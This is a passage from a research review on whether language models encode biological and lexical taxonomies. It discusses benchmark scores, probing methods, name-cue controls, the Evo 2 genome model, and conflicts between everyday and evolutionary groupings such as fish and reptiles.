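| Grok 4-20 reasoning | 200 | 295 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 294 | 69 |

All 31 scored at least 197 on the general questions. The leading models therefore now know specialized material almost as well as general material, but they still know rare material less well than common material.

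Format could explain some of the remaining gap, because every question in the rare tier requires the model to write the answer itself. Scores on the 310 choice questions ranged only from 299 to 310, while scores on the 290 fill-in questions ranged from 111 to 277. But Gemini and GPT-5.5 both did worse in the rare tier than on other fill-in questions. Gemini answered 187 of the 190 fill-in questions outside the rare tier correctly, or 98%, compared with 90% in the rare tier. GPT-5.5 made only six errors outside the rare tier, so it scored at least 97% on the other fill-in questions, compared with 69% on the rare ones.

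The format therefore doesn't explain most of the drop, though rarity may not be the only cause. Many of the rare questions require a model to identify a genus from small anatomical details or to choose between competing classifications. None of the 31 runs produced *Ostericum*, a genus in the carrot family, from a description of its calyx teeth and fruit ribs. A model might fail that question and still place *Ostericum* in the correct family.

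The five models Uryu tested also scored higher on better-known groups of species, averaging 95.6% for vertebrates and 95.1% for plants, but 89.1% for invertebrates and 87.5% for fungi. Fame doesn't fully explain the scores, since the models did better on amphibians (97.1%) than on birds (93.9%). The test covered only species with a formal conservation assessment, so it left out truly obscure ones.

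Models still do much worse on medical codes when the wrong options are close to the right one. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave 61 newer models 6,000 ICD-10-CM questions from MedConceptsQA, split equally among three difficulty levels. Average accuracy across all models ranged from 52.6% to 78.1% depending on the level. Many of these models are small, so the averages understate what the best ones can do. Open-weight models with more than 40 billion parameters averaged 94.5% on the easy set.

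Assigning codes to clinical notes is harder because there are no options to eliminate. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes that it finds. On artificial notes, Llama 3 70B scored 0.18 for exact ICD-10-CM codes before it was trained for the task and 0.70 afterward. The trained model scored 0.86 for broad categories.

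Unfamiliar words may cause some of these errors. In *LLM-Hype*, Ji, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one term was a kind of another. Three models classified nearly all pairs about people and animals correctly but made more mistakes on terms from environmental science, food and science. Most of these mistakes were rejections of true pairs, and adding definitions of both terms to the question generally helped most. The differences are rough, with only 40 pairs per topic, but they suggest that a model may fail to place a term because it hasn't learned what the term means, even if it has learned the category.

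These newer tests don't cover language families, so they can't show whether the low scores on Glottolog have improved.

### What the answers mean for probing

Researchers have to question the same model they plan to probe, because high scores from the best models don't show that a smaller model has a specialist hierarchy worth probing. They mostly probe small open models, whose hidden states they can read. On the easy medical questions in *Medmarks*, the large open-weight models averaged 94.5%, while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters averaged 41.4%.

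The format of those questions determines which items pass a knowledge filter. With four options, a blind guess passes a quarter of the time, but only once in 64 attempts if the researcher shuffles the options and requires three correct answers out of three. Shuffling also exposes models that respond to an option's position. On one small medical test, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points when Warner and colleagues shuffled the options and by 2 points when they kept the order fixed. But repetition doesn't remove name cues, because a model that relies on the spelling will give the same answer every time.

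Requiring the model to produce the name is stricter, but it excludes items that the model can recognize. When Rayeed and colleagues asked for an organism's common name, the models were right for 3.9% of the images. When given four options for the same images, they were right for 64.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the difference may come from strict marking, since many organisms have several common names. Even so, a filter based on the open question would have removed nearly all the images, including many of organisms that the models could match to a name.

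Extended reasoning can also change which items pass the filter. In PTTB-600, it raised scores on fill-in questions by 6 to 22 percentage points in eleven pairs of runs, but by at most 2 points on choice questions. A probe usually reads the hidden state at a term's name, before the model has reasoned about it. If the model can place a genus only after working through several clues, that hidden state may not yet contain the family. Items for a probe should therefore pass the filter without extended reasoning.

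A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one, because a model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to what it has stored. Llama 2 7B answered "I don't know" to 87% of TaxoGlimpse's hard yes/no questions about diseases and to all of those about organisms. It almost always gave an answer to multiple-choice questions, and scored 41% on diseases and 27% on organisms. It therefore had some knowledge of diseases that its yes/no answers didn't show, but on organisms it did little better than guessing.

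*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares language models with counterparts that were also trained on images, using questions about pictures in which words such as "dog" were replaced with broader WordNet categories. It concludes that the additional training mainly helps models use taxonomic knowledge they already have. If so, two models can give different answers about a hierarchy and still represent it in much the same way.

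For this reason, items that a model gets wrong are better probed separately than discarded. If the probe places them correctly as often as the others, even when their names contain no cue, the model stores more of the hierarchy than its answers show. If the probe succeeds only on items that the model answers correctly, the probe's failures could come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

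## Linnaean ranks: probing models for order, family, genus and species

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, asked a language model to classify thousands of species and then trained linear probes on its hidden states. The probes classified the species almost perfectly, although the model had made many mistakes on the same taxonomy. The model may store a classification that it can't give in its answers, but the way biologists name organisms could also explain the result.

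### Ranks and the NCBI Taxonomy

The system of ranks goes back to the 18th-century naturalist Carl Linnaeus. Ranks put groups in order, but groups of the same rank can differ greatly in size. The dog family, Canidae, has only a few dozen species, while the largest weevil family has tens of thousands.

Labels often come from the NCBI Taxonomy, which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information maintains for organisms with public DNA or protein sequences. According to *NCBI Taxonomy* (Schoch, 2011), every entry, or node, has a permanent number, and one file lists each node's number beside its parent's. Each node has only one parent, so the database forms a tree. Another file lists names. A node has one current name and often several synonyms, because biologists sometimes move a species to another genus or describe the same species twice.

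Many nodes have no Linnaean rank. Theria, for example, sits between Mammalia and Primates and includes marsupials and placental mammals but not the platypus. It is a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. The tree has many such nodes where biologists have worked out the branching in detail, so some species are many more steps below the root than others. *Taxonomy Identifiers (TaxId) for Biodiversity Genomics* points out that the branching is unresolved in other parts of the tree. A node there may have many children because nobody knows which of them are most closely related.

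Keeping only the main ranks avoids the uneven depth but changes which group counts as a parent. Mammalia becomes the parent of Primates, although several nodes lie between them in the full tree. The choice affects any measure based on the number of steps between two terms, such as the one Nava and Wyart used for WordNet.

### Why the answer key needs a date

In 2021, the correct phylum for the bacterium *Bacillus* was Firmicutes. The following January, DDBJ (2022), a Japanese sequence database that shares NCBI's taxonomy, announced 42 phylum names for bacteria and archaea, including Bacillota in place of Firmicutes. A model trained mostly on older text will probably still answer "Firmicutes", and a test with the new names will mark it wrong. The expected answer can also depend on which NCBI source the test uses. According to NLM Technical Bulletin's *Status Update* (2023), NCBI's taxonomy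 browser had the new names by spring 2023, but some of its bacterial data files did not.

Renaming a parent group affects only tests that use its name, such as multiple-choice questions and Sakata and colleagues' linear maps. A probe that sorts bacteria into groups will get the same score whatever biologists call the groups.

When biologists regroup organisms, probes are affected too. The American Ornithological Society's *65th Supplement to the Check-list of North American Birds* (2024) split the house wren and the barn owl, and merged three species of redpoll into one. It also merged genera of bitterns and split a genus of plovers. A probe that distinguished the three redpolls perfectly would now make distinctions that the checklist doesn't recognize. NCBI (2024) also announced revisions to the higher classification of birds, budding yeasts, bacteria, archaea and viruses.

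Specifying a date doesn't always determine the correct classification. Before AviList published a consensus list of the world's birds, three popular checklists classified birds independently and sometimes disagreed. NCBI warns that its taxonomy is "not an authoritative source for nomenclature or classification".

Anyone who uses the NCBI Taxonomy as an answer key should therefore accept synonyms as correct. They should also save a copy and report its date, because NCBI updates the files every hour, as Schoch notes. The files also list merged and deleted nodes, which helps researchers match old labels to new ones.

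### Testing every level from root to leaf

Tan and colleagues wanted to know why models that accept images can recognize an anemone fish but fail to say that it is a vertebrate. In the first version of their paper, *Vision LLMs Are Bad at Hierarchical Visual Understanding* (May 2025), they attributed this failure to a lack of knowledge in many "state-of-the-art" language models. In the revised version, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, they limit this claim to open-source models.

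They built questions from six taxonomies, five of which they also used for the main text-only tests:

| Taxonomy | Levels | Leaves | Source of the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist animals | 6 | 5,388 | biology, phylum to species |
| iNaturalist plants | 6 | 4,271 | biology, phylum to species |
| CUB-200 birds | 4 | 200 | biology, order to species |
| ImageNet animals | up to 11 | 397 | WordNet |
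| ImageNet artifacts | up to 7 | 491 | WordNet |

iNaturalist is a website where people share photographs of wild organisms, and ImageNet is a large collection of labeled pictures. Artifacts are man-made objects such as musical instruments and machines. The WordNet trees contain everyday groups such as "fish", which leaves out land vertebrates and so is not a clade.

Each question offers four options from the same level. The three wrong options are the labels that an image-matching model rated most similar to the picture. For the text-only version, Tan and colleagues replaced the picture with the name of the leaf and kept the options, which produced about 700,000 questions. In one question about the order of the black-footed albatross, the options are the orders of ducks, pelicans, albatrosses and grebes.

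The main measure is hierarchical consistency, the share of items for which the model is right at every level:

consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of items, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer for item i at level j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. One wrong answer at any level makes the product for that item 0. The metric's name is slightly misleading, because a model that consistently classified whales as fish would still score 0 on whales.

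The measure gives lower scores on deeper hierarchies, even when accuracy on individual answers is the same. The text-only question already contains the leaf, so the model has three levels to answer for the birds and five for the iNaturalist species. If it gets 90% of individual answers right and its errors are independent, it will score 0.9³, or 73%, on the birds and 0.9⁵, or 59%, on the iNaturalist species.

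### Text-only scores

These are the percentages of items that the language models placed correctly at every level. All the models except GPT-4o are the language components of open-source models that accept images.

| Model | iNaturalist animals | iNaturalist plants | Birds | ImageNet animals | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 12 | 28 | 33 | 57 | 29 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38 | 41 | 49 | 66 | 35 |
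| InternVL3-8B | 54 | 47 | 60 | 70 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52 | 64 | 64 | 68 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68 | 73 | 91 | 82 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83 | 88 | 93 | 85 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 97 | 99 | 90 | 42 |

A model can score low on whole paths even when it gets most individual levels right. In one run on the birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right at 90% of levels but got the whole path right for only 66% of items.

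With pictures, the same model's score fell to 19% on iNaturalist animals and 18% on plants. After an adjustment for failures to recognize the species, models did better with pictures on the taxonomies where they did better with text. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the open-source models in the table. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the language component limits the whole system. But each correlation is based on only five taxonomies, and one of them, artifacts, has low scores with both text and pictures.

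Training on images didn't cause the problem. The original language models generally did about as well as the versions adapted to images, or worse.

### Why everyday artifacts score so low

Every model except LLaVA-OV-7B scored lowest on artifacts. This seems to contradict the idea that specialist hierarchies are harder, since names of household objects are far more common in text than names of plant genera.

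All seven models scored much higher on the ImageNet animals than on the artifacts, and depth doesn't explain the difference. Categories are on average 6.1 levels down in the animal tree and 4.3 in the artifact tree, so depth alone should make the animals harder.

The quality of the labels is a better explanation. WordNet listed "instrument" and "musical instrument" as siblings, although a musical instrument is a kind of instrument. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for such errors and then corrected or removed the categories, but they still describe WordNet's intermediate categories as abstract and vague. The questions make this worse. They don't specify a level, because the branches of the ImageNet trees vary so much in length. A question may just ask what type of artifact something is, and more than one option could then be a reasonable answer.

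The effect of model size also suggests a problem with the labels. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to GPT-4o, the score on iNaturalist animals rises from 52% to 97%, but the score on artifacts rises only from 35% to 42%. If missing knowledge were the main problem, the artifact score should have risen much more. A score of 42% also doesn't require many errors, because a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly will get all four right on only 41% of the paths.

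The artifact scores are therefore weak evidence about whether common terms are easier than rare ones. ImageNet's animals make a fairer comparison, although they also include some specialized terms, such as "indigo bunting". All the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better on these animals than on the iNaturalist species, while GPT-4o did worse on them. This pattern would make sense if rare terms limit small models and imprecise labels limit strong ones.

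### Missing knowledge or trouble answering

Tan and colleagues conclude that open-source language models lack taxonomic knowledge, but some of their results suggest that this is only part of the problem. When they put the complete bird taxonomy into the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's text-only score rose only from 66% to 75%. A quarter of the birds still had at least one wrong answer, even though the prompt contained every correct answer. Adding as many as five solved examples didn't help.

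They also trained the model further on text-only questions about 3,771 of the plant species. Its score rose from 64% to 88% on plants and from 52% to 63% on animals. Since questions about plants don't teach a model which families animals belong to, the gain on animals probably came from practice with the format or from better use of knowledge the model already had.

### Right angles without right answers

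Park and colleagues' right angles between parent and child vectors don't guarantee correct answers either. Tan and colleagues drew the same kind of plots for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after its training on images, and again found right angles. They then gave the text-only questions about ImageNet animals to Gemma, the family in which Park and colleagues had first found the pattern:

| Model | Right at individual levels | Right at every level |
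|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 42% | 1% |
| Gemma-2B, instruction-tuned | 70% | 17% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 40% |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 80% | 29% |

Gemma-2B's score of 1% understates its knowledge of taxonomy. The large improvement after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, suggests that the original version had trouble with the multiple-choice format. But even the tuned version got the whole path right for only one animal in six. This is less surprising if the right angles come from words appearing together in text, as Nava and Wyart argue. A vector that is similar for all mammals doesn't ensure that the model will choose "mammal" when someone asks about a particular species.

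*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B, a later model. It breaks hidden states into simpler features and looks for groups of features that influence an answer. For 26 animals, the group for a species' class was generally contained in the group for its order, which was in turn contained in the group for its family. Clustering the animals by how many features they shared produced a tree that was very accurate for classes but had notable mistakes for orders and families. The model also made mistakes when asked to classify the animals, and using these features to change its answers worked poorly.

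### What the probes read

For their text probes, Tan and colleagues gave plant and bird names to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt and trained a separate linear classifier for each taxonomic level. Two of their four prompts included the correct answer, so success with those is uninformative. Of the other two, one contained the question without its answer, and the other contained only the name.

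Even with these prompts, probes of the model's deeper layers were nearly perfect for the plants. In multiple-choice questions, the same model had placed only 64% of the plants correctly at every level. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the hierarchy well but can't decode it.

The results may have a simpler explanation. The 2,508 training species and 1,763 test species were chosen so that both sets shared all the higher groups, including genera. A probe could therefore place a held-out *Verbascum* species by its name alone, using the family it learned for that genus in training. It would also appear consistent across ranks, because each genus belongs to only one family, order and class.

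The comparison also favors the probes because they learned from thousands of labeled examples, whereas the model had none in its prompt. For the image probes, Tan and colleagues reported the best test score from any point in training, which tends to inflate results. They used the same training set-up for text.

The image probes avoid the problem of names. On plant photographs, they identified the species 65% of the time from 4,271 possibilities, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 42% of the time when choosing among four. But the probes did about as well on the image vectors before these reached the language model. The results therefore show that the photographs contain enough information to identify many plants, but they don't show what the language model has learned about taxonomy.

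### Name cues in Latin names

The cues in scientific names differ in what they reveal:

| Name | Visible part | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| *Panthera leo* | *Panthera* | the genus |
| Felidae | Fel-, -idae | the genus *Felis*; the rank of family |
| Rosaceae | Ros-, -aceae | the genus *Rosa*; the rank of family |
| Bacillota | Bacill-, -ota | the genus *Bacillus*; the rank of phylum |
| Halicoviridae | -viridae | a family of viruses |

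The ending of a taxon's name rarely indicates its parent taxon. Endings don't help a model answer Tan and colleagues' questions, because all four options have the same rank and usually the same ending. But a probe trained to separate animal families from orders may learn only to detect "-idae". Such a probe could also mistake virus families for animal families, because virus family names end in "-viridae", according to ICTV's *Etymology of Taxon Names*.

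The stem of a family name is more revealing, since a model can match "Rosa" with "Rosaceae" without knowing any botany. But the stem helps only with the genus that gave the family its name, so it gives no hint that apple trees (*Malus*) also belong to Rosaceae.

Taxonomic revisions can introduce new cues in names. "Firmicutes" doesn't resemble "Bacillus", but its replacement, "Bacillota", does, because the revised rules for naming bacteria require a phylum's name to come from one of its genera. Virus names are changing too. INSDC's *NCBI Taxonomy* (2024) announced that about 3,000 viruses would receive two-part species names in 2025. A test of the same organisms may therefore get easier after a revision, even if the model hasn't changed.

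Cues may also explain an odd result in Tan and colleagues' text-only tests. They shortened the plant taxonomy by asking about genera instead of species, which left one question fewer. Scores should have risen, but they fell slightly:

| Model | Starting from species | Starting from genus | Starting from family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 60 | 80 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 41 | 38 | 65 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 28 | 28 | 55 |

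Tan and colleagues suggest that this level is a bottleneck for the models' hierarchical reasoning. But if the species name already contains the genus, the genus question they removed was very easy. Starting from the genus keeps all the hard questions but removes the second word of the species name, which might have helped the models. Scores rise once the family question is also removed.

### A control that removes the cues

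A researcher can remove the strongest cue by putting all the species of a genus in the same set, either training or test. A probe for families would then train on some genera in Rosaceae and be tested on others, such as *Malus*. No training example would contain the word *Malus*, so the probe would have to get the family from something the model had learned about *Malus*. Families with only one genus would have to be left out.

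The hidden state could still reflect spelling patterns that related genera share. A letters-only baseline, trained on the same split, would measure how accurately spelling alone predicts the label. Suppose the probe scores 98% when species of the same genus appear in both the training and test sets, and 60% when they don't, while the baseline scores 45% on the split with no shared genera. Only the 15-point gap between the probe and the baseline on that split would be evidence that the hidden state contains information beyond spelling.

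In tests that use the parent's name, the researcher should also drop the genera that families are named after, since holding out *Rosa* doesn't remove its resemblance to Rosaceae. When testing for the species, the researcher can ask for only the second part of the name. Rayeed and colleagues do this in their image benchmark, so a model doesn't get credit at the species level for repeating the genus.

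Common names can serve as another check, but some also reveal the family. "Black-footed albatross" and "Laysan albatross" share the word "albatross", but "lion", "ocelot" and "cheetah" share no word with each other or with "Felidae". If a probe trained on names like the cats' still recognizes cats it hasn't seen, spelling is an unlikely explanation. This check works mainly for familiar animals, because few beetles have such names.

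The most complete control for rare groups is to invent the names. For each of three runs, Sobotka and colleagues invented a new set of words and assigned them to the tree, so spelling could not consistently indicate a category. Researchers could do the same with real taxonomy by replacing every organism's name in a set of descriptions with an invented one and training a model on the result. This would test whether a model can learn the tree from descriptions, but not whether existing models have already learned it.

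### Genome models

Models trained on DNA avoid the problem of names. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), by researchers at the company Goodfire and Stanford University, compares the hidden states of the model Evo 2 with an evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Evo 2 predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text, and Arc Institute trained it on genomes from all domains of life.

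The tree came from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB). The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects how much they differ in 120 genes. This answer key can also change, because the database follows changes in taxonomic opinion, according to *GTDB release 10*. But branch lengths don't depend on which groups taxonomists call families or orders, so they avoid the problem of uneven ranks.

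The researchers took random stretches of 4,000 DNA letters, covering about 5% of each genome. Comparing the same gene in every species would have made the test too easy, because similar sequences produce similar hidden states in almost any model. They averaged the hidden states from layer 24 of 32 over the second half of each stretch to get one vector per species.

They looked for both curved and flat structure in these vectors. The shortest route along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between its endpoints. To estimate the lengths of such routes, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbors and added up the angles between linked species along the shortest chain. The resulting distances rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances. Nearly all the exceptions involved Mycoplasmatales, an unusual order of bacteria without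 cell walls.

They then trained a linear map to a flat ten-dimensional space in which the similarity of two species would match their evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98, and the ten dimensions accounted for about 70% of the variation in the vectors. Goodfire therefore describes the tree as mostly flat, with additional curvature.

Unlike the plant probes, this test held out whole clades. The correlation was about 0.9 for those clades and about as high as in training for species held out in the ordinary way. The difference shows how much easier the test is when close relatives of the test species appear in the training data. A map with a correlation of 0.9 could still misplace close relatives, because most pairs among 2,400 species are distant ones, and these largely determine the correlation.

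DNA has cues comparable to those in names, because related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C and to use similar short sequences often. Goodfire could predict a genome's position in the ten-dimensional space from how often each combination of up to four letters occurred in it, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore be picking up the overall composition of the DNA, which happens to follow the evolutionary tree. These patterns are more meaningful than the ending "-idae" because they arise from evolution. A useful baseline would be to fit the same map directly to the letter counts. If that recovered the tree equally well, Goodfire's result would be weak evidence that Evo 2 had learned anything beyond them. The researchers also did not edit the hidden states to find out whether the model uses this structure in its predictions.

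Flat space may also fit the deepest branches poorly. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) compares two purpose-built models of evolving sequences, one with a flat internal space and one with a hyperbolic space. In hyperbolic space, room grows exponentially with distance from the center, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with each split. Both models reproduced the diversity of real sequences, but the hyperbolic one represented deep evolutionary relationships better. But its designers imposed that geometry, whereas Evo 2 developed its own during training.

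## When everyday and evolutionary classification disagree: fish, reptiles, fruit and trees

Evo 2 learned from DNA, which carries a record of descent. Language models learn from text, in which people group living things by appearance, habitat and taste as well as by ancestry. Everyday and evolutionary classification agree on many groups but not on fish, reptiles, fruit or trees. A probe of these groups therefore measures different things depending on which classification the labels follow, and several published tests have mixed the two.

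### Groups that leave out descendants

Here is a simplified evolutionary tree of seven animals. Each pair of parentheses encloses a clade:

(shark, (trout, (lungfish, (dog, (lizard, (crocodile, sparrow))))))

"Fish" covers the shark, the trout and the lungfish, but the smallest clade that contains all three also contains the dog, the lizard, the crocodile and the sparrow. A lungfish is more closely related to a dog than to a trout. "Fish" is therefore a paraphyletic group, which means it leaves out some descendants of its members' common ancestor.

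"Reptile" is paraphyletic as well. It includes lizards and crocodiles but not birds, although crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Mammals and birds are both clades, so a test that uses only these two groups can't show whether a model has learned the everyday or the evolutionary classification.

"Tree" conflicts with ancestry in another way, because it describes a form of growth. Oaks, palms and pines are all trees, but an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine. The rose family includes both apple trees and strawberries.

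Biologists define a fruit as a reproductive organ of a plant, so a green bean is a fruit. Cooks contrast fruits with vegetables and count a green bean as a vegetable. In *Moons Are Planets*, Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021) use this example in an argument about how astronomers should define planets. They consider both definitions valid for their own purposes, though only the botanical one helps to explain how plants evolve.

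Everyday classification also changes. Metzger and colleagues note that people once counted nearly everything that lived in water as fish, including whales, jellyfish and starfish, but have since largely adopted the biologists' view. The names "jellyfish" and "starfish" still reflect the old grouping, and a model's training text may include writing from both periods.

### Why everyday groups ignore ancestry

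The anthropologist Brent Berlin found that many unrelated societies name and group living things in a similar way, with a few broad groups such as tree, bird and fish, and many narrower ones such as oak or robin. The narrow groups often match a biological species or genus, while the broad ones often match no clade. The everyday and evolutionary classifications that a probe tests for should therefore conflict mostly near the top of the hierarchy. The anthropologist Scott Atran found that people rely especially on the narrow groups when they guess which hidden traits living things share.

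Cecil Brown compared animal names in 144 languages and proposed that languages add broad terms in a rough order. Words for fish, bird and snake come first, in no fixed order. Words for mammals and "wugs", Brown's label for worms and insects together, come later. Critics have questioned the accuracy of his data.

Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, asked whether efficient communication could produce such an order. In their account, a good set of names keeps the following quantity small:

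I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

The complexity of the names, I(M; W), is the number of bits of information that a word W carries about which animal M the speaker means. Their accuracy, I(W; U), is the information that the word carries about the animal's features U. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to simplicity.

A small example shows why this favors everyday groups. Suppose a crocodile, a lizard and a sparrow are equally common, and the only feature that matters is whether an animal has scales or feathers. If two of the animals share a word and the third has its own, the complexity is 0.92 bits whichever two share. If the crocodile shares a word with the lizard, the word always reveals the feature, so the accuracy is also 0.92 bits. If the crocodile shares a word with the sparrow, as ancestry would suggest, the accuracy is only 0.25 bits.

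Zaslavsky and colleagues used 113 kinds of animals and 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed, and gave familiar animals more weight. The most efficient system with two categories separated fish from everything else. With three, wugs became a category too, and with four, birds separated from mammals. This roughly follows Brown's order, except that wugs appeared early and snakes never had their own category. The features included appearance ("is big") and use ("is edible"). Ancestry could affect the result only through listed features that reflect it.

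The study doesn't concern language models. But if texts about animals mostly describe such features, a model that learns from word co-occurrence should also tend to group fish together.

### How published tests mix the two systems

Park and colleagues encountered this conflict when they replaced WordNet's animal categories in their illustrations. WordNet's animal branch follows neither ancestry nor any other single principle, since it contains "domestic animal" and "young" as well as "chordate", "invertebrate" and "aquatic vertebrate". The researchers had GPT-4 generate new lists of animal and plant words and checked them by hand. They divided the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects.

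Two of these six groups, fish and reptiles, are paraphyletic. The lists also treat all six as siblings, although mammals and birds share a much more recent common ancestor with each other than either does with insects.

The test of 593 noun categories and the edits to the final hidden state still used WordNet's categories. WordNet lists fish under aquatic vertebrates, and when a parent category had only one child, Park and colleagues merged the two. That may be why "fish" is missing from the WordNet branch.

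The theory's prediction depends on whether birds are classified as reptiles. Suppose the vector for animal is (2, 0, 0) and the vector for reptile is (2, 1, 0). If birds and reptiles are separate groups of animals, the bird vector might be (2, −1, 0). The step from reptile to bird is then (0, −2, 0), which has a dot product of −2 with the reptile vector. If birds are a kind of reptile, the bird vector must contain the whole reptile vector, as (2, 1, 1) does. The step is then (0, 0, 1), at a right angle to the reptile vector. A researcher could measure this angle in Gemma, but would have to fit the reptile vector without any bird words, because overlapping word lists produce right angles by themselves.

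Sakata and colleagues call their version of these animal words Linnaean, and its top level includes "fish" as a possible answer. The name is historically fair because Linnaeus had a class for fishes, but the classification doesn't follow ancestry. The middle level also departs from ancestry by listing Artiodactyla (even-toed hoofed mammals) separately from Cetacea (whales and dolphins), although hippos are more closely related to whales than to cows.

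One error in their results resembles the old everyday classification of dolphins as fish. For "dolphin", the map for Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose Cetacea, but at the next step it chose fish instead of mammal. This is only weak evidence that the model classes dolphins as fish, because the second step started from the hidden state of "Cetacea", not "dolphin". The link from Cetacea to mammal had also passed the knowledge filter, so Llama had presumably chosen "mammal" for Cetacea when asked. The mistake came from the linear map, perhaps because texts about whales and texts about fish both mention the sea.

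Rayeed and colleagues dealt with this conflict explicitly in their image benchmark, Bio-VQA. They wanted 10,000 photographs from each of ten groups, including fish. They took their names from the GBIF Backbone, which combines many species lists into one classification but has no single group for fish, so they assembled "fish" from six classes covering ray-finned fishes (under two overlapping names), sharks and rays, chimaeras, coelacanths, and lungfish.

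Rayeed and colleagues also had to assemble "reptiles" from four classes, because the GBIF Backbone lists "Reptilia" only as a synonym. Reptiles make up a tenth of the images, so a model that answered "Reptilia" for every reptile could lose 10 percentage points at the class level under exact matching, though they also report a softer score that accepts synonyms. The order questions leave out reptiles, which may help explain why nine of the 18 models did better on order than on class.

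*Beyond Individual Facts* combined everyday and Linnaean classification by describing two "colloquial groupings", dogs and birds, with Linnaean ranks. For the phylum Chordata, the dog set used facts about chordates other than mammals, and the bird set used facts about chordates other than birds. Chordata is a clade, but the facts under that label covered only a paraphyletic part of it.

### What experiments show about the models

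No published experiment seems to measure which classification a language model's hidden states follow for groups on which the two disagree. The tree of 26 animals recovered from Gemma 2 2B doesn't settle the question, because its accurate split into classes fits both classifications. The closest evidence comes from experiments on similarity and context.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions such as whether robins are daxable, given that birds are daxable. "Daxable" is an invented word, so the models could not have learned which animals it describes. Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members, and the other half consisted of a category and something outside it that was either very similar to it or very different.

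The main measure of similarity came from experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. By this measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82). A model that relied only on similarity would therefore be more confident that bees share a property of birds than that penguins do.

The models' answers matched category membership for 79% to 85% of the pairs. The models also gave "yes" a higher probability when the two things were more similar, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68.

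Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that determines the answer. They trained a procedure to find a subspace, copied its contents from one prompt into another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the one that category membership predicts. It did in 80% to 85% of cases on a balanced set, but in only 63% to 67% on a set with only dissimilar members and similar non-members (chance is 50%). The subspace therefore contains information about similarity as well as membership. When the team measured similarity with another language model's word vectors, success fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the similarity measure.

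These categories were everyday ones, such as bird and vehicle, so the experiment doesn't compare everyday classification with classification by ancestry. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that the relevant kind of similarity depends on the property. Bears and whales probably share an artery because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might share a way of hunting because both are predators. An invented word such as "daxable" doesn't indicate which kind of property it refers to.

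Context can change what a model's vectors represent. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared vectors from language models with people's ratings of how strongly members of a category have a given feature. The prompt gave two examples with extreme values of the feature before each item. The vectors matched the ratings well, even when the comparison left out the extreme values. A similar prompt might make the vectors reflect either the botanical or the culinary meaning of "fruit".

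Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, found less flexibility when they tested the Pythia and OLMo 3 models on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and fast. A supportive context should make the feature more likely, so "fast" should be more likely after "airplanes with strong engines are" than after "airplanes are". This was true for 82% of pairs in the smallest Pythia model but only 50% in OLMo 3 32B, which is no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the basic statement more strongly. If so, mentioning a kitchen may not change a model's answer even if the model has learned the culinary category.

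Sobotka and colleagues taught models one grouping of invented names and then a second that conflicted with it, and the models gradually lost the first. But when a prompt implied a different grouping from the one a model had learned in training, the model followed the prompt's grouping when extending new properties.

Natural text probably mixes everyday and evolutionary groupings throughout training, so learning one need not erase the other. But the result with prompts complicates any test of context, because if a biology prompt includes examples of which animals belong together, the model may learn the grouping from those examples. The test then won't show that the model had already stored the grouping.

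### A test that could separate them

The simplest test would compare the hidden state of "crocodile" with those of "lizard", which everyday classification also calls a reptile, and "sparrow", which is a closer evolutionary relative. "Lizard" would probably be closer, but this would not be good evidence that the model represents an everyday category of reptiles. Crocodiles and lizards look alike, and texts about zoos and cold-blooded animals mention both, so a model that had learned only about their looks, or only which words appear together, would give the same result.

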